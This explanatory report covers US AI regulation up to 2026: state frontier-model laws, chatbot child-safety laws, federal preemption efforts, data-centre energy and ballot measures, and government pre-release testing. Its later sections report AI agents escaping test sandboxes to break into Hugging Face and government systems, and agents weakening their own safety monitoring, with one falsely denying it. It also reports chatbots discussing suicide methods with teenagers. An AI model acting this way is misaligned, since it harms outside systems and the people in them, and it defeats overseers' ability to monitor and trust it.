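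- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A developer is not responsible for the risk of harm when its model merely repeats information that anyone could find elsewhere, such as a recipe from a public textbook.

A safety framework must describe how the company sets risk thresholds, tests against them, reduces the risks, protects its model weights and handles dangers from its own internal use of models. The states do not prescribe particular tests or decide how much risk is acceptable. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. The EU is stricter because the European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk regardless of its framework.

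Developers have to report most incidents only if somebody has been hurt. In Illinois, for example, they must report stolen model weights or a loss of control if these cause death or injury. Even if nobody has been hurt, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. In September 2026, after several hacking incidents, Newsom told state agencies to recommend ways to extend the reporting duty to loss of control more generally, according to Mills.

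The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois forbid companies from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds the same evidence may have to rely on general employment law.

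The biggest difference is that Illinois requires audits. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, which prevents it from hiding bad results, a practice auditors described in New York City. The audit will still be only as demanding as the framework. California chose a voluntary version in September 2026. Its SB 813 sets up independent organisations that can assess AI systems for companies that want this, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor.

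The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $2 billion in revenue would risk 0.05% of a year's sales for a violation in California, compared with 3% under the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Unlike most of the laws described so far, those in New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, so the states' offices should not run short of money as easily as New York City's did.

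States revived parts of SB 1047 within two years of its veto. New York and Illinois adopted its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois also adopted its audits. No state has adopted its shutdown requirement or its ban on release.

### Chatbots and children

The frontier laws do not cover harm that happens to one person at a time. If a chatbot contributed to 60 separate suicides, they would not count as a "single incident" with more than 50 victims. State action on such harm began with lawsuits by families.

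In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbot characters, killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, saying ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Both companies later added protections for teenagers, and Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

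California responded with Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots that has been in force since January 2026. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for preventing content that encourages self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break. They must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas neither Colorado's decision law nor the frontier laws give individuals a new right to sue.

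SB 243 is milder than China's companion rules, which forbid virtual partners for minors. Its rules for children also apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to ask about age. But a parent in California can sue the operator without waiting for an official to act.

Other states have followed with several new laws, including Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which Governor Polis signed on 29 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

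State attorneys general have also used their existing powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. States can sue a company for misleading customers about safety under ordinary consumer-protection law, without an AI statute, much as Italy's regulator could act against ChatGPT under the GDPR.

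The federal government has found these laws harder to oppose. The White House has said it will not target state laws that protect children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

### The federal attempts to override the states

Federal law takes priority over state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can override state laws expressly, or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or intrudes on a field that Congress meant to regulate alone. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law too, but only with authority from Congress.

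The first serious attempt to override state laws was in the 2025 budget bill. In May the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas drafted a version that tied the ban to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. It would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules, and many Republicans did not want to defend that to parents or to their own governors. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican leaders tried again in November. That attempt also failed.

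Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to some broadband funds. He also asked two regulators, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission, to look for ways to preempt state laws.

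An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, argued this within days, and little since has contradicted him. Jung reports that by late June 2026 only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The Commerce Department had not published its list, and that delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission.

The FTC proposed a policy statement on 1 July, more than three months late, arguing that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had already repealed that law, as *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

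The pressure had some effect. MultiState reports that Virginia legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of the threat to broadband money, and that the White House pressured Republicans in Florida and Utah. Nationwide, however, legislators introduced more AI bills than in 2025.

The administration went back to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws that impose "undue burdens". The most detailed response came on 4 June, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

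Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft offered federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes duties that would have covered the same developers as the state frontier laws, with the same $500 million threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Outside organisations licensed by the government would have checked large developers twice a year. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a month-long violation could cost $30 million, far more than a single violation costs in any state. But developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, five times as long as in New York or Illinois.

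Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a federal minimum into a "federal ceiling", because states could no longer respond to new dangers in how companies develop models. The industry group NetChoice generally supported the effort but found the audits too aggressive. The House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. The draft's sponsors have since moved to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. After her party won the House in November, Trahan proposed that stronger state laws should remain in force.

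### How much of a patchwork is there?

Supporters of preemption say companies cannot cope with many conflicting state laws. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who backed the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

This argument is weak for frontier developers. Only three states have laws covering them, and those laws use the same computation threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, and almost the same list of contents for a safety framework. A developer can comply with all three by following the strictest version of each duty. It would report incidents within 72 hours, hire the auditor Illinois requires, protect whistleblowers everywhere and file registration forms in two states. That is modest extra work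 for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, especially one that already has a safety framework for the EU.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls the result a de facto national standard. All three laws would let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead if the state officially recognised it, though Illinois requires the federal standard to include audits.

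The three laws could still diverge, because New York's regulator can write its own detailed rules and any of the legislatures can amend its law. A separate and fair democratic objection is that three states with about a fifth of the country's population have in effect set policy for the rest. It concerns who should decide, so it would apply even if the laws were identical.

State and local laws differ much more on the use of AI in decisions about people. An employer might use a program to rank job applicants and treat the ranking as one factor among several. In Colorado it would have to notify applicants. In New York City it would need an audit only if the ranking outweighed every other criterion. California's privacy rules might not cover the program at all, because they apply to tools that wholly or largely replace human judgement. Connecticut has added a requirement that employers state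 in mass layoff notices whether AI or other new technology was a cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that want narrow rules, complains in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's draft definitions are broader than those in California and Connecticut. The definitions do differ, and many of these laws also apply to companies far smaller than a frontier developer.

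The June draft would have done little about this, because it would have replaced the nearly uniform frontier laws and left in place the more varied laws on automated decisions.

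## 2019 to 2026: energy, water and the backlash against data centres

In 2026 voters in American towns began to restrict AI by limiting the data centres it runs in. A data centre is a building full of servers, with the equipment to power and cool them. Researchers had raised concerns about AI's environmental impact in 2019, but they mainly asked how much carbon dioxide came from training one model.

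### From training emissions to everyday use

The best-known early estimate dates from 2019, when Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst studied programs that process language. They multiplied the chips' power draw by the training time, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the total to carbon dioxide using the average emissions of American electricity. They estimated that training an ordinary translation model emitted about 87 kg. An architecture search, in which software tries many versions of a model to find the best design, emitted 284 tonnes, nearly five times as much as a car over its lifetime. Many later accounts gave the second figure as the emissions from training any AI model.

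That figure was also far too high. Google had run the search, and in 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimated its emissions at 3.2 tonnes, one 88th of the earlier estimate. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used full-size models, but Google had used small stand-ins, which made the estimate about 19 times too high. Google's chips and data centres were also more efficient than the team had assumed, which accounts for the remaining factor of about five.

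Emissions also depend on where a model is trained. Patterson's team estimated that training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Training BLOOM, an open model of about the same size, took a third of the electricity but emitted only 25 tonnes, because it was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. BLOOM's emissions double if the count includes making the hardware and keeping it switched on between jobs.

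### A billion prompts a day

As chatbots spread, attention moved from training models to running them. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. This covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle backup machines and cooling. The active chips alone would have given a figure of 0.10. For a billion such prompts a day:

0.24 Wh × 10^9 × 365 = 8.8 × 10^10 Wh, or about 0.09 TWh a year

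A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours. Training Llama-3-70B, the Meta model from the earlier compute example, took about 0.0045 TWh, judging by the chip-hours Meta reported. These prompts would use as much in under three weeks.

But the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, about 5,500 times as much as the billion prompts, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Much of the rest went to work unrelated to chatbots, such as storing files, streaming video and running companies' databases. AI also uses energy for training, recommendation systems, and requests for images, video and long tasks. The IEA says these requests can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

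Google's median barely reflects these heavy tasks. If 1% of the billion prompts each used 1,000 times as much energy as the others, total consumption would rise elevenfold, to about 0.96 TWh, but the median prompt would still use 0.24 watt-hours. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can reasonably ignore the electricity, but a government planning power stations needs the total, which Google did not publish with its median.

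### Where the totals come from

Nobody meters all the world's data centres, so analysts estimate their consumption from the equipment:

energy = number of servers × average power per server × hours × PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a building's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20%. The other terms are harder to estimate. For example, an analyst who assumes that servers run at 80% of full power will get a total a third higher than one who assumes 60%. The IEA bases its forecasts partly on expected shipments of AI servers, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*.

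Other analysts add up the grid connections that developers request. This gives much higher figures, because developers often ask for more power than they will use and many projects never go ahead. In Britain, for example, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. Britain is very unlikely to build them all.

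The IEA's forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 has been fairly steady. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later, or about 3% of the world's electricity. In November 2026 the agency put it at roughly 1,000 TWh under current policies, as reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

AI's share is less certain. The IEA reports that data centres used about 70 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of 17%, while use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. Unless other sites cut back, the increase at AI-focused sites was at most 70 TWh. Because that increase made up a third of their 2025 use, they used at most about 210 TWh, a little over 40% of the total. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, who based his estimate on how many AI chips factories could produce, had put AI's share at up to a fifth in early 2025 and thought it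 could approach half by the end of that year.

Estimates of water use vary far more. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside calculated in 2023 that GPT-3 used 10 to 50 millilitres for each medium-length answer. Google's figure for its median prompt in 2025 was 0.26 millilitres. Google's system was newer, and Google counted only the water consumed at its own sites, while the Riverside team included water that evaporates at power stations. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and about 800 billion through the electricity they bought. The larger figure probably includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, much of which would occur anyway.

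### Why the local effects can be large

Industry, household appliances and commercial buildings were the main causes of the growth in the world's electricity use in 2025, and data centres accounted for only part of it, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). But demand from data centres is concentrated in a few places. The IEA expects data centres to cause almost half of the growth in American demand to 2030. A large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction in 2025 would use as much as two million, according to slides by the IEA (2025).

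A developer proposed an 11-building, 800-megawatt data centre campus in Janesville, Wisconsin. At full power it would use 7 TWh a year, about 80 times as much as the billion daily prompts. Its noise, power lines and demand for water would affect the neighbours, wherever the people sending the prompts were.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and its customers use a billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents of those costs. If a new data centre uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the existing plants and lines can supply it, the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new plants and lines, and spreads that cost over all customers, the charge rises to 12 cents.

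The second case seems closer to what happened in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states, including Ohio. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of these payments for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. In that region at least, residents who blame data centres for higher bills therefore have some evidence.

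### Reporting, permits and prices

European rules mostly require disclosure. Since 2024, EU law has required the operator of any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year its energy and water use, its reuse of waste heat and its share of renewable power. The public sees only combined figures, and operators don't have to separate AI from other work. The published measures include power usage effectiveness (PUE), but this doesn't reflect a site's size, because a site that doubles its servers and its cooling keeps the same PUE.

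The AI Act requires an energy figure for general-purpose models, which can be estimated from the computation used. Providers must give the figure to the AI Office on request but need not publish it. Having it would help officials avoid a mistake like the one in 2019. Neither law limits energy use.

The US federal government has encouraged data centre construction, while states have tried to protect other electricity customers and the grid. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new sites in an emergency. Ohio's utility regulator approved a rule for AEP Ohio, one of the state's biggest utilities, requiring new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, for up to 12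 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the requests had evidently been speculative, and without the rule other customers might have paid for unneeded power lines.

Some governments have temporarily stopped construction. Amsterdam and Singapore paused new data centres in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator later stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. By 2024 data centres were using over a fifth of Ireland's electricity.

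### The ballots of 2026

Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first American referendum against data centres in April 2026, Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*. The vote did not stop a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that was already coming to the city. The measure requires voters' approval for any special tax district worth or costing $10 million or more, and does not mention data centres. Such districts use a project's future property taxes to pay for its roads and pipes. The measure passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, and business groups challenged it in court.

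Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, went further on 2 June, when voters banned data centres throughout the city. Only another vote can reverse the ban. The final count was 10,321 to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

On 3 November there were 41 local measures, and voters took the side of limits in 40 of them. Reports sometimes treat all 40 as new restrictions, but 13 were defeats for proposals that favoured data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, lists the 27 that passed:

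| Type of measure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | One each in California and Florida, three in Ohio |
| Partial ban | 12 | A ban on large sites only |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | All in Maine |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio, where land must now be zoned for the purpose |
| Voters' approval for large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio, above 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day |
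| Financial guarantee | 1 | Perry, Ohio, for developers that want certain tax breaks |
| Non-binding statement | 2 | Both in Illinois |

Twenty-five of the new measures are binding. Of the 13 defeated proposals, seven were only advisory, but four would have rezoned land in Wilmington, Ohio, for a proposed $6 billion project. The only exception to the pattern was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain industrial developments.

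Partial bans typically limit a site's power. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned sites above 25 megawatts. A site at that limit would use about 0.22 TWh a year, enough for some 20,000 American homes or, using Google's figure for energy per prompt, 2.5 billion text prompts a day. The limit allows hospitals and banks to run their own servers but excludes the large campuses that AI companies want.

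The result exaggerates how united the country is. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) had counted 38 measures by September, 31 of which came from citizens' petitions, so the votes tended to happen where opponents were already organised. But opposition isn't confined to those towns. In an October poll cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Voters worried about electricity, water, noise, land and pollution.

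Petitions can also fail before they reach a ballot. A judge in Missouri ruled in March that residents of Independence could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Ohio, campaigners wanted to put the 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution and needed 413,487 valid signatures by July. They now hope for a vote in 2027, but Kasler (2026) reports in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* that record turnout in November has made this harder, because the number of signatures required depends on how many people voted in the last election for governor.

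### The industry's replies

Technology companies point first to efficiency, and their figures are impressive. Google said that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has been dropping at least tenfold a year. But data centres' total energy consumption rose by 17% in 2025, because people used AI more and gave it more demanding tasks. Efficiency gains have slowed the growth in demand, but there is no sign yet that they will reverse it.

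The companies also pay for new clean power, and are the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity under long-term contracts. But the wind and solar farms they contract with may not be generating when the servers run. Google's figure of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide per prompt takes its clean-power purchases into account, and the same electricity from the average American grid would emit about three times as much. Some developers are also building their own gas plants because grid connections take so long. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas could be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

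In 2025 the IEA expected data centres' emissions to rise from 180 million tonnes to 300 million by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). A year later the IEA raised its 2035 figure to about 350 million. That would be about 2% of global electricity emissions, so data centres are a small but growing part of the climate problem.

Tax revenue is a stronger argument for data centres in some places than in others. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the counties and cities with established sites. They also found that a typical building employs about 50 people once it is running. The state gave up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in one year. Whether a town gains therefore depends mostly on the deal it negotiates, which is the subject of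 the measures in Port Washington and Perry.

The most ambitious reply is that AI will save more energy than it uses, for instance by running factories and power grids better. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save 13 exajoules a year by 2035, equal to 3% of the energy the world consumes. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centres to use in 2030. The savings depend on companies adopting the tools, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the energy sector is struggling to do so. The IEA also estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel out the savings. The savings are also a poor argument for any particular site, because a controller that saves power in a cement works doesn't need a campus the size of Port Washington's.

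### Do limits on data centres regulate AI?

A resident of Monterey Park can use the same chatbots as before the ban, since the servers can be in another state. CoStar, a property data company, reports that some builders have already changed their investment plans in response to such votes. Singapore is the clearest example of displacement. During its pause, which ended in 2022, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, where land and power were also cheaper. The IEA now expects data centres to cause up to a fifth of Malaysia's growth in electricity demand to 2030.

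Moving a data centre elsewhere solves the problem for people who object to its noise or water use, but the effect on the climate depends on where it goes, as the difference in emissions between GPT-3 and BLOOM shows. A ban in a place with clean power could easily increase emissions.

Limits would affect AI itself if enough places adopted them to make computing scarce, but that has not happened. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, mostly on data centres, and the IEA expected that spending to rise 75% in 2026. The IEA also raised its 2030 forecast in the same month as the November votes. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections have probably held back construction far more than voters have. Statewide limits could still block large computing clusters. A cluster large enough to fall under the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 order would have needed about 100,000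 of that year's best chips and more than 100 megawatts. A 25-megawatt limit would keep such a cluster out of Ohio, although a developer could build it in Indiana or spread the work over several sites.

Unlike Biden's order, the ballot measures cover only the building, so a 25-megawatt limit applies equally to a site that trains a frontier model and one that streams films.

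## 2026: security incidents and government testing of new models

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal AI rules and trying to stop states from writing their own. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that in September 2026 the vice president was still stressing the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But in June the administration had begun asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, because new models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to endanger hospitals, banks and the government's own networks. Pressure for such testing grew when AI agents (models that use other software to carry out long tasks on their own) broke into several outside systems.

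### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too dangerous, according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The model helped inspire the Trump administration's first attempt at an order on AI safety, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026).

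Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found yet. When a researcher reports one, the maker writes a patch, but users are exposed until they install it. Finding serious flaws used to take scarce experts a lot of time, which limited attackers as well as defenders. A model that does this work quickly helps both, but it helps attackers more, because they need only one serious flaw that defenders haven't closed, and a rural hospital may take months to install a patch. Defenders therefore gain a good deal if they can use a new model a few weeks before everyone else.

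No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. Another developer with a similar model could have released it immediately, and the government might have learned what the model could do at the same time as criminals.

### Break-ins by AI agents

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the agent was taking a security test when it escaped from an environment meant to keep it off the internet. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the break-in to how aggressively the agent pursued the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had cheated but had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

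This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that cheats by breaking into another company fits one premise of the argument about existential risk, that AI systems may pursue goals in ways their developers did not intend. The incident is much weaker evidence about whether such systems would resist correction, and two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are more relevant to that question. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

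Other companies had similar accidents, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Robles's publication, Nextgov, reported that American agencies were among the targets. These are the main cases:

| Developer | What its models reached | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July |
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare data portal, in June | The Australian government learned in September |
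| OpenAI | Data at the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission; an attempt on an Education Department website | Press reports in September |
| Anthropic | Outside companies' systems, in four cases | By September |
| Meta | Systems beyond its test environment | August |

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

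Australia's prime minister called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay before the government learned of the breach was arguably worse than the breach, since a government that does not know about an intrusion cannot check what the intruder saw or fix the security flaw. American rules gave Australia little help. California had the only state law on frontier AI in force, and it requires developers to report most incidents to the state only if somebody has been hurt.

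### The June order

The White House prepared an order in May, but Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he had doubts about the order, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026). Defense One (2026) attributes the retreat to industry complaints of overregulation. The main dispute was over how long the government would have with a new model. The May draft gave it up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

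Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text of the order, number 14409. It told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
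2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can start fixing flaws early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than that. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

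The order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It made prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers a priority. That priority is unlikely to affect a developer whose agent escapes by accident, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional or knowing access.

The order differs from Biden's in almost every respect:

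| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| Models | Above a published compute threshold | Above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and others | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | Documents and test results | The model itself |

Trump's version measures what a model can do, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether a model is covered, which would be possible if the threshold were a published number of operations.

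The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give a federal standards agency access to their models before release. It also says the new scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer refuses to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find a problem.

A review shortly before release also does nothing to prevent earlier accidents inside the company. OpenAI was still testing the agent that attacked Hugging Face.

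### An unpublished framework and a "morally binding" accord

The administration had finished the framework for these reviews by 3 August and arranged to discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework. It was still unpublished ten weeks later, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models.

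On 29 September Trump signed a second order and, separately, an accord with AI companies. The order deals with terminology rather than safety. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026) with "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now use in official documents (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

The accord is about safety but binds nobody. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

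- monitoring of each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including checks that it does not hack or enter systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Unlike the June order, the accord covers a model's training as well as its release, so it at least addresses the kind of accident that hit Hugging Face. But Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The text leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn the measures into law. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility".

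The accord's provisions for an outside auditor and a board committee are more specific than the testing pledges that four of the six companies made at the White House in 2023. A company that skips the audit faces no fine under the accord, but Illinois will require an audit by law from 2028.

### Is this a licence without a statute?

The June order rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which directly contradicts Conner's description of the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. A developer can decline the review, or release its model after learning that it did badly.

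The argument for calling it a licence is that companies may be unable to refuse in practice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points out that it sets up lasting arrangements, with classified NSA benchmarks and a review period that the government manages. Developers also want federal contracts and good relations with the White House. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The June order does not give officials that power, but a developer that knows of this case may reasonably doubt that the next request is optional.

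There is no public evidence that officials approve or reject each release, so calling the arrangement a licence overstates it. But it has some of the drawbacks of a licence without the usual protections, which are criteria that applicants can read, a written decision and the right to appeal to a court. The threshold is classified and the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a judgement is technical or political. That matters more when the president's supporters are openly hostile to one of the developers, as they are to Anthropic.

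Democrats have mostly made the opposite complaint. Representative Don Beyer, co-chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, objected that the order still allowed companies to do too much, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). A statute could address both complaints by making the duties compulsory and the government's powers explicit.

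### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had drafted the Great American AI Act, introduced such a bill on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin, cited that week's news that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

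The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk almost unchanged. It divides developers of frontier models into three groups, using their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents |
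| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a government-licensed verifier |

The spending test covers some companies that state laws do not. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would have a large developer's duties under the bill, but it falls far below California's $500 million revenue threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules to smaller models that became dangerous through better design.

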